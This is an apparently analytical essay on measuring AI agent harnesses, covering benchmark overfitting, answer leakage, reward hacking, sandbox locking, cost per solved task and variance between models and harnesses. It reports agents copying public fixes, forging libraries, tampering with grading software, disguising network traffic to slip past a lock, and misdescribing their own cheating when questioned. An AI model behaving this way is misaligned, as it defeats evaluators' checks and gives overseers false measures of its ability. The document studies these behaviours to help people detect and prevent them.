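The replay harness is an extreme case of what ARC Prize calls *task-specific overfitting*, in which someone who knows the public games builds or configures a system and then tests it on those same games. *Domain-specific overfitting* is broader and covers systems made for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on synthetic lookalikes or writing suitable strategies into the harness. ARC Prize counts even hand-picking tools as this kind of overfitting.

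### Would a hidden test set be enough?

One could argue that such harnesses need not be excluded, because a hidden test set would penalise the overfitted ones. The replay harness has no recordings of the hidden games and would presumably score close to zero on them. ARC Prize relies on this when it verifies selected community submissions. Its staff audit the code, swap in the semi-private tasks, run the system and compare the result with the public score.

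The reply works well against task-specific overfitting but less well against domain-specific overfitting. The hidden games use the same grid, actions and scoring as the public ones, so a harness built for this type of game keeps much of its advantage. Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. ARC Prize wants to know how a model performs on problems nobody prepared it for. A builder who claims only to have made a better player of ARC-AGI-3 can use domain-specific help, as long as they declare it.

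For a verified submission, ARC Prize requires the public and semi-private scores to be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies by version. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and closely matched to them in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize's April paper and its later policy contradict each other on whether the third version's public games are easier or harder. A harness that scores ten points more on the public games may not be overfitted at all if they are easier, but the gap is a warning sign if they are harder. The limit applies to the absolute difference, so the harness passes in both cases.

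At low scores, the 15-point limit excludes very little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, so any semi-private score from 0% to 28% would have been within the limit.

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 may be too tight. The benchmark's semi-private set has 120 tasks, and for a system that solves about half of them, chance in the selection of tasks typically shifts the score by roughly 4.5 points. A wrapper could therefore exceed the limit without overfitting. If Poetiq's public score of over 60% and its semi-private score of 54% came from the same configuration, the gap was more than twice the current limit. That is some evidence of overfitting, though chance could account for much of the gap.

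### Answers inside the harness

Some builders have put the answers into the harness. After several incidents, the Terminal-Bench team changed the rules of its version 2.0 leaderboard to distinguish *cheating* from *reward hacking*. Under the new rules, a submitter is cheating if they alter the benchmark to their agent's advantage or give the agent task-specific information. Reward hacking is when the model exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure.

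An agent called OB-1 carried encrypted solutions inside its program, and the leaderboard team removed it. Another, called Pilot, uploaded each task's tests during setup. Its makers called this an accident, and the team removed the entry but invited them to resubmit.

ForgeCode's case is harder to classify. Its agent starts each task by writing a file of notes, and on several tasks it copied the solution from the internet into that file. The team set those trials to zero, its penalty for reward hacking, but did not remove the whole submission. ForgeCode's 79.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 may predate this correction, which is worth checking before using the score as a comparison.

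New tasks would have made OB-1's stored solutions useless, but an agent that looks up answers as it works could still find the answers to new tasks if anyone has published them.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

Answers leak especially easily in benchmarks made from old bug reports, because the real fix is usually public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs SWE-Bench Pro, reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

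The 114 lost tasks are about 16% of the original 731. If the testers had marked every copied solution as a failure, they would have subtracted 48 points instead of 16. Copying a fix evidently doesn't prove that the model couldn't have written one, so the fairest correction is to rerun those tasks without access to the answers.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports similar results from a separate audit. A model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web. In 9%, it had found the fix in the repository's own history, which still contained later changes. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

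When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model seems to have needed roughly a quarter of those fixes. In the audit by Dan and colleagues, the share was about a third.

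A builder could easily mistake this effect for a gain from the wrapper. If the baseline runs in a sealed environment and the wrapper runs in an open one, Opus 4.8 could appear to gain 14 points from a wrapper that does nothing. The same problem arises when the wrapper adds web search and the baseline has none.

Prompts can have a similar effect. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping. Many harnesses now push the model to continue, as LangChain's does when the agent tries to finish early. There is no evidence that this led to cheating that raised LangChain's score, but a builder who adds such a prompt should check for cheating before and after adding it.

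### Locking the network and grading in a clean container

Dan and colleagues now run every agent under what they call a *locked protocol*. While the agent works, it can reach only the server that runs the model. They also remove the fix from the repository's history and disable web tools that run outside the sandbox, since those tools would bypass the network block.

When the agent finishes, the newer setup saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task's container and runs the hidden tests there. The older setup ran the tests in the container the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. A script that repaired nothing could get full marks by tampering with the software that runs the tests.

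They describe what these measures caught:

- With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 runs downloaded the repository the task came from. The lock prevented all of this.
- In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside material as traffic to the model's server. The lock refused it.
- Some agents that couldn't download a software library forged one. Their solutions passed in the container they had worked in and failed in the clean one.

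The protocol has two acknowledged gaps. Regrading does not catch a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues audit the patches separately. A model may also have memorised a fix during training, which no network lock can prevent. ARC Prize saw signs of similar familiarity with its puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the correct colours for the number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours the numbers stood for. Memorisation distorts a wrapper comparison less than a headline score because both sides use the same model, but a wrapper might still prompt the model to recall more.

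Guarding against exploits needn't hurt honest performance. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) protected the grading files, restricted what the agent could read and checked each step in a set of multi-step office and engineering tasks. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that hiding the tests from coding agents reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored those scores but still allowed some forms of cheating.

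Blocking web access can also remove the improvement a wrapper is meant to provide, such as better web research. A benchmark built from unpublished code is a better choice for such a wrapper, because the agent can use the web as it would at work and there is no published fix to find.

Labs can apply some of these measures to their own headline scores. Poolside, which develops the Laguna models, says in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to some form of cheating. It removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks, used a model to search all its own runs for copied solutions, and followed up by hand. It found no significant cheating and reported the check alongside the scores.

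A clean container does not help if the grader checks the wrong thing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a data-collection test whose wrapper handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report about it. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. A set of invented records received the same score as the correct set.

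Once the researchers left those decisions to the models and graded the records against the true ones, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. A builder can easily run the same check by replacing the model with a simple script. If the score hardly falls, the benchmark measures little of what the model does.

### How common cheating is

After reaching 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, jumploops discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. The harness's supervisor and workers may have helped, but the score is not good evidence of that until someone has checked the successful runs for cheating.

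METR had the same trouble with Sol in June, when it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, when it left them out. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. It also believes that a harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

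The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July). The rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI questioned models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that automated reviewers caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger repairs. Removing access to the answers is therefore safer than relying on detection, though a builder should do both.

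More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in early December 2026. For 20 models, it reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. It also reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

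Gray Swan's definition covers more than copying an answer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A builder therefore can't use the rates to work out how much of a coding score is false. The rates do suggest that the choice of base model greatly affects how much checking a wrapper's results will need.

### Do longer runs and more tools make it likelier?

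A long run gives an agent more time to find a shortcut, and each tool may open another route to the answer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that agents working on long software projects tried to cheat on 15 of 20 audited tasks, though none of the attempts earned any credit. Some attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, and each used at most 45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task needed.

Thaman varied length more directly by linking tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits were rare in the shortest chains, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. But the fifth step was also the first whose result the agent couldn't check, so length may not have caused the jump. Thaman also tested harder versions of the same tasks, in which honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose or stayed the same for all 13 models,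 most of them from 2024 and 2025.

Zhong and colleagues used coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Averaged over the 2025 models they tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Harnesses with more tools also mostly had higher cheating rates.

Wording had a much larger effect than either. On one set of these tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On a harder set, letting the model stop and flag a faulty task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. A builder can easily add both to a harness.

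Newer agents also run for longer, in outer loops that keep revising a program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests for each feature of a program and held back other tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but more rounds of revision didn't close the gap between their visible and held-back scores, and in several settings the gap grew. With Codex, the gap was largest in a loop that always kept the version with the best visible score, which is the twenty-versions problem within a single run. The same loop did comparatively well with OpenCode.

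These results are better evidence of fitting to visible tests than of deliberate cheating. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, and some of it was, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent can also produce a gap by honestly building features that fail to work together.

Cursor's figures allow a rough look at reasoning effort, which usually means longer runs. The table gives the points each model lost on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, when Jain closed off the answers:

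| Model | Low | Medium | High | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |

Opus 4.8 lost about twice as much at the two highest settings as at the lower ones. The pattern in the other rows is weaker, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

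Memory may matter as well as length. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games and kept their context from one game to the next. They often needed several games to discover an exploit, but once an agent had used it, it almost always used it again. Two of the five models never cheated in this setup. A harness that stores lessons between tasks could plausibly preserve a shortcut in the same way.

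None of these studies varies only the length of the run or only the set of tools on a current frontier model and counts how often the model deliberately cheats. The older experiments make it likely that more time or more tools would increase cheating, but they don't show how large the increase would be with a particular wrapper. A builder whose wrapper gives the agent more of either can measure any increase by running the wrapper and the baseline under the same lock and checking both sets of transcripts.

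## Comparing at equal cost

A wrapper that calls the model ten times per task usually costs several times as much as a single attempt. Before crediting the gain to the wrapper's design, a tester should measure the plain model's score on the same budget. The tester could raise the model's reasoning effort, have it try again after a failed check, or take a vote among several answers. If one of these methods matches the wrapper's score, extra computation is enough to explain the gain.

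The demand for such comparisons goes back to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They retested three published coding agents on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. The agents debugged their own code, searched among alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. For comparison, the researchers built three much simpler baselines:

- *Retry* called the model up to five times, until its code passed the example tests that came with the problem.
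- *Warming* did the same, but made the model's replies more random with each try.
- *Escalation* started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after a failure.

"AI Agents That Matter" tested three published coding agents against warming, a baseline that retries failed problems at increasing temperatures. It ran each method five times on all 164 HumanEval problems. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

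The papers on those agents did not test such baselines, so their scores couldn't show that debugging or reflection helped. This is a problem even for a researcher who doesn't care about money. The 2024 paper leaves open whether the more elaborate methods help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

### Cost per solved task and the frontier

The *cost per attempt*, C, is the average bill for one try at a task. If a fraction R of attempts succeed, the *cost per solved task* is

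C / R

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives the cost per solved task from the number of attempts needed. If attempts are independent and succeed at rate R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. An agent that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs $0.80 per solved task. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

On a benchmark, testers usually divide the total cost by the number of tasks solved. This gives the cost per solved task in one pass through the tasks, which can be far below the average cost of retrying every task until it is solved. In the mixed benchmark from the discussion of sampling, the model succeeds 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% on the rest. At $1 per attempt, one pass costs $3.33 per solved task. Retrying until every task is solved would cost about $10.90 per task, because each hard task needs 20 attempts on average.

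The formula also assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. Suppose one agent costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time. By the formula, the first costs $0.50 per solved task and the second $2.50. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time reviewing each attempt, those figures rise to $25.50 and $8.75.

A buyer can't judge from a single ratio how much a higher score is worth, so researchers also plot score against cost and mark the *frontier* (or Pareto frontier), the best score available at each cost. A wrapper that scores higher and costs less, as the Provider Adapter did with GPT-6 Astra, moves the frontier without any trade-off.

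Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier with straight lines, because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. Suppose a plain model scores 50% for $1 per task at low effort and 70% for $5 at high effort. A wrapper that scores 58% for $3 is below the frontier, because sending a random half of the tasks to each effort level would average 60% for the same $3.

### Giving the plain model the same budget

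To build an equal-budget baseline, a tester first measures what the wrapper costs per development task. The tester then tries two or three ways of spending that amount on the plain model, picks the best, and compares it with the wrapper on held-out tasks. For example, the $30.57 that Poetiq's system cost per ARC-AGI-2 task would pay for about 38 attempts by plain Gemini 3 Pro. If the wrapper can run example tests, the plain model's attempts should have those tests too. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of the tests along with the wrapper's design.

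Raising the reasoning effort is the easiest baseline, but it isn't always a strong one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. Those models date from 2025, but LangChain's agent had a similar problem with GPT-5.2-Codex, running out of time at the highest effort.

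Teams of agents are where equal budgets matter most, since every agent has to read instructions and the other agents' messages. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each call when K agents talk for T rounds within a total budget B:

B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC_k) / (K·T))

Here C_k is the overhead of agent k. With 20,000 tokens, four agents, three rounds and an overhead of 2,000 tokens per agent, each call has 1,000 tokens for reasoning. A single agent with the same overhead has 18,000. *PACE* cites a study by Tran and Kiela in which single agents matched or beat debating agents at question answering when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

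If all the agents in a team use the same base model, a single agent can play every role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that this costs no more than running separate agents, because the provider can reuse the computation it has stored for the shared text.

These arguments don't mean that the plain model always does better. A wrapper that scores above the ceiling on voting at the same cost, for instance, has produced a gain that more votes can't.

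### Ten runs with and without a harness

Naresh Jain, a software founder (not the Jain of the Cursor audit), gives a small worked example in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026). Agents running in Codex had to build a web service that handles product searches, calls an ordering system and publishes a message about the first product found. They worked from the same detailed brief, ten times with a harness and ten times without.

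The harness supplied specifications, worked examples and test feedback while the agent was coding. When the agent finished, the service had to pass all 178 tests in a separate acceptance set. The harness had no access to the answers for those tests.

On this task, GPT-6 Sol passed in all ten runs both with and without the harness. An attempt cost about $0.406 without the harness and $2.679 with it, or 6.6 times as much. Since every attempt succeeded, these are also the costs per solved task. Attempts with the harness also took nearly three times as long.

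With GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the harness raised accepted runs from three out of ten to all ten. A Luna run with the harness cost $0.273, 33% less than a Sol run without it. The harness was worth paying for with Luna but not with Sol, so testing it on only one of them could have led to the wrong decision about the other.

Luna's failures were narrow. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment by an AI agent called Foma, even the rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Some returned the wrong status code after a timeout, and one looked for a password under a slightly wrong name. A specification with examples can settle details like these.

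An equal-cost baseline for Luna would be several attempts without the harness, and by a rough estimate it could be hard to beat. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of Sol's prices. If plain Luna used about as many tokens as plain Sol, each attempt would cost around two cents, and $0.273 would buy 13 attempts. With a 30% success rate, at least one of the 13 would be acceptable 99% of the time.

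The user would still need a way to find the acceptable one. The harness's own tests might do this if they ran once at the end of each attempt. Foma reports that Jain recommends a single final check for models that already succeed unaided, but has not measured that arrangement. Every run used low reasoning effort, so Luna at higher effort is another untested baseline.

### Large differences in tokens, small ones in score

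Jain's experiment covers one task. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with a 15-minute limit per task, for 300 trials in total. They included tokens from failed runs when calculating tokens per solved task.

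| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points within a model, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. With 50 tasks, only the largest gap in pass rate came close to being distinguishable from zero.

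The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose averaged 18 turns per task with Qwen and 25 with MiniMax, so its totals work out to only about 750 and 560 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and history at every turn. Liu and Han measured the instructions and tool definitions alone at 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads the file tree in advance, so its token count is very likely incomplete.

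They took Goose's token counts from a different field than the one they used for the other two harnesses. They mention accounting as one possible cause of the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. They counted tokens the same way for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, and those counts differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

Liu and Han priced each run from its own tokens and found differences of a similar or somewhat larger size. The cost gap between the cheapest and most expensive of three harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of four, depending on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the pass rate from the more expensive harness. A light harness can also be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text per call at the start, but it took 141 steps, compared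 with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three.

The largest comparison comes from Runta, which sells environments for running agents, in collaboration with Baseten, which sells access to models. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* reports 27,280 runs, with four attempts at each of 62 terminal tasks for every combination of 22 harness configurations and five open-weight models. All harnesses ran with default settings and maximum reasoning effort. Switching from the cheapest harness to the priciest raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.8 to 5.0, depending on the model.

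The cheapest harness also changed with the model. Codex CLI had the lowest cost per task with GLM-5.3 but the 16th lowest with Kimi-K3. Across all models, four harnesses were on the frontier. OpenCode v2 was the cheapest of them, at $0.561 per task, and ZCode had the highest pass rate, 61.9%.

Runta attributes 92.8% of the variation in cost to the model and 2.3% to the harness. The list prices of the five models differ by a factor of 20 or more, and the harness's share would have been much larger if the prices had been similar. Its small share therefore doesn't mean that the choice of harness is unimportant.

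Runta also tested how much its winners depended on the choice of tasks by resampling the 62 tasks 4,000 times. Codex CLI remained the best value with GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of the samples, but Alma, the winner with Kimi-K3, came first in only 25%. The general finding that costs depend on the pairing of model and wrapper is therefore more reliable than most of the specific recommendations.

### What the bills leave out

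Cost reporting has become much more common since 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks, and the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. ARC Prize publishes costs next to its scores. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) logs the cost of each task and cites the 2024 paper as its reason. joelniklaus's *Harness Leaderboard* charts harnesses by cost and accuracy for a chosen model and reasoning effort.

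Such charts usually show the cost of running an agent but omit the cost of developing it. A search program has to test every candidate it produces, and *BayesFlow* (2026) points out that this testing adds to the cost. AHE ran ten rounds on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with at least two runs per task in each round, for a total of at least 1,780 runs before anyone uses the harness.

If development costs F and the finished wrapper costs v per task to run, the full cost per task over N tasks is v + F/N. In one experiment in *AI Agents That Matter*, optimising a question-answering agent that used GPT-3.5 cut its running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the optimisation after 1,350 tasks. A product with thousands of users would reach that number quickly, but most of the benchmarks on which people report wrapper gains have fewer tasks.

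Reported costs can also leave out failed runs. On Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, the dashboard for an earlier version of its study, OpenCode ranks first of 12 by median cost per *successful* task and fourth by median cost per task. The first measure ignores what OpenCode spent on the half of the tasks it failed. The dollar amounts in the two lists, $0.06 and $3.24, are so far apart that they may not use the same unit, so only the rankings are useful.

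Cached tokens make token counts misleading in the other direction. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and most of what an agent sends is text it has sent before. In Jain's experiment, plain Sol used about 1.08 million tokens per run. At Sol's ordinary input price of $2 per million, that would cost at least $2.15, but the estimated cost was $0.406, so most of the tokens must have been cached. Caching also explains why the harness used 10.5 times as many tokens as plain Sol but cost only 6.6 times as much. The discount varies widely, and Liu and Han found that one provider charged 28.7% of the full price for cached input and another 3.3%.

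A model run on the tester's own machines has no list price. *Mint-Agent* (2026), which presents two models for financial work, prices them as if they cost the same per token as the public models they were built from. The larger one beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.7 points and, on that assumption, costs $0.213 per question, compared with $0.959 for Sol. The $0.213 excludes the cost of training the model.

Finally, prices change, sometimes within months. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after release, and launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 at no more than half the price of their predecessors. A wrapper that was good value in August could have been poor value by October with the same code. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so readers can recalculate costs at current prices. For agents, cached input needs a separate count.

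## Separating the wrapper's effect from the model and from chance

An agent that attempts the same benchmark twice rarely gets the same score. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. A wrapper that seems to add 3 points in a single run may therefore have added nothing. Even a real gain may depend on the model, and the same wrapper may not help a different model.

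Researchers who have tried to separate the wrapper's effect from the model's and from chance disagree about how large it is. Zhang and colleagues ran several models in several wrappers and found 7.8 times as much variance between wrappers as between models. Dan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and attributed 2.7% of the variance to the model and 0.3% to the wrapper. These results contradict each other less than they appear to, for statistical reasons.

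### Leaderboards, paired runs and full grids

The easiest evidence to get comes from leaderboards, where anyone can find two entries for the same model and subtract one score from the other. It is also the weakest. For example, the teams that submitted the nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 may have used different effort settings, and they had some choice about which runs to submit.

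In a paired comparison, one tester runs one model in two harnesses with the same tasks, limits and grader. Each task serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between tasks matter much less. But the result holds only for that model.

A full grid runs every model in every harness. Unlike a single paired comparison, it can show whether a harness helps all the models or just some of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses. The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the grid. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses, three times each, on 65 tasks that involve speeding up a slow web application. This required 1,755 runs of up to two hours each.

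### The error in a paired difference

Suppose a tester runs n tasks with and without a wrapper. Let b be the number solved only with the wrapper and c the number solved only without it. The gain is (b − c)/n. Tasks solved both times or neither time don't affect it.

The same counts give the uncertainty. Each task contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference. The average of the squares is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance for one task. Dividing that by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gain:

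√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Dan and colleagues ran the model Inkling on 642 tasks in two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Pi. It solved 64 tasks only in mini-SWE-agent and 27 only in Pi. The difference is 37 tasks, or 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of √(91 − 2.1)/642, or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is 2.9 to 8.6 points.

A reader who knew only the two scores, 89.9% and 84.1%, would have to treat them as independent, which would make the standard error 1.9 points and the interval about a quarter wider. This is a good reason to publish task-by-task results along with the totals.

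When the arms disagree on few tasks (b + c is small), the exact version of McNemar's test is safer. It assumes that the wrapper makes no difference, so each disagreement is equally likely to favour either arm, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found that two runs typically disagreed on about six. Even if all six favoured the same harness, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in 32, which is barely significant by the usual standard. They calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that a test on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

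### Repeated runs don't add tasks

Running each task several times reduces luck, but ten runs of 50 tasks are not 500 independent observations. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If each arm runs n tasks m times, the variance of the average gain is roughly

(T + R/m) / n

T measures how much the wrapper's true effect varies between tasks, and R measures chance variation between runs. More runs reduce only the second term. If the wrapper helps a lot on a few tasks and hurts on others, only more tasks will make the average more certain.

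The usual way to account for this is a *task bootstrap*. A program draws n tasks at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each task drawn. It computes the gain, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used this method on 80 coding tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 attempted twice in each of two harnesses. Of the paired runs that disagreed, 17 favoured one harness and 19 the other. If all of the nearly 160 pairs are treated as independent, the formula gives an interval of roughly −9 to +6 points from these counts. The task bootstrap gives −10.0 to +7.5, which is about a fifth wider.

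A second run can also overturn a conclusion. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on 445 tasks. In the next run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after a correction for testing several pairs. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first of the three harnesses in one run and last in the next.

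They propose using a rerun with the same harness as the control. If swapping harnesses changes the results no more than that rerun does, the tester has no evidence of a harness effect.

### Splitting the variance

A full grid allows a further step. The variance of the scores in the grid divides exactly into three parts:

total = model + harness + interaction

The model part measures how much models differ after averaging over harnesses, and the harness part measures how much harnesses differ after averaging over models. The interaction is what remains, and it is large when a harness helps some models much more than others.

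Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. Their minimal harness kept the whole history in order, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved version compressed old history, retrieved relevant parts of it, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full version also checked the model's work, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The average scores were:

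| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The harness accounts for about 87.5% of the variance in these nine scores, the interaction between harness and model for 9.5%, and the model for 3%. The published ratio of 7.8 is calculated slightly differently. It divides the average variance across harnesses for a fixed model by the average variance across models for a fixed harness, so both numbers include the interaction.

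Dan and colleagues split up the variance in the pass-or-fail results of individual runs by GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three harnesses. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task.

Individual outcomes vary so much that nearly any harness effect looks tiny on this scale. By the same measure, the harness in the grid from Zhang and colleagues would account for only about 0.7%, even though it changed the average score by 10 points. So the 0.3% figure isn't enough to show that harnesses hardly matter.

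To compare the two studies fairly, we have to remove the variation due to tasks and runs from the second. The model then accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. The studies' results still differ on whether the model or the harness matters more. The harnesses' average scores differed by 10 points in one study and 3 points in the other.

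### The case for large effects

In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, scores often vary as much between harnesses as between models, or more. They call this the *Binding Constraint Thesis*. Their theoretical argument treats the harness as a controller. The model sees only the context it receives, so the harness determines whether important information stays in that context, how soon the model gets feedback about an error, and whether a run that has gone wrong can recover. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on this view it can't replace a missing feedback path.

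The argument explains how a bad harness can ruin a good model's work. It doesn't establish that competent harnesses differ much, because they may all supply the feedback the model needs. The paper acknowledges that experiments must settle this, and says its thesis would be refuted if the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness in a grid of comparable models.

The researchers' choice of models and harnesses made a large ratio of harness variance to model variance likely. They picked the three models because they had nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Similar scores suit a thesis about comparable models, but they also keep the model variance small. The researchers also deliberately left common safeguards out of the minimal harness. Without that harness, the ratio drops from 7.8 to about 3.3.

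They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models among nine possible comparisons, the most that can occur with three harnesses. But if the models were equally good and every ranking were random, we would expect 4.5 reversals, so the count is weak evidence of real interactions.

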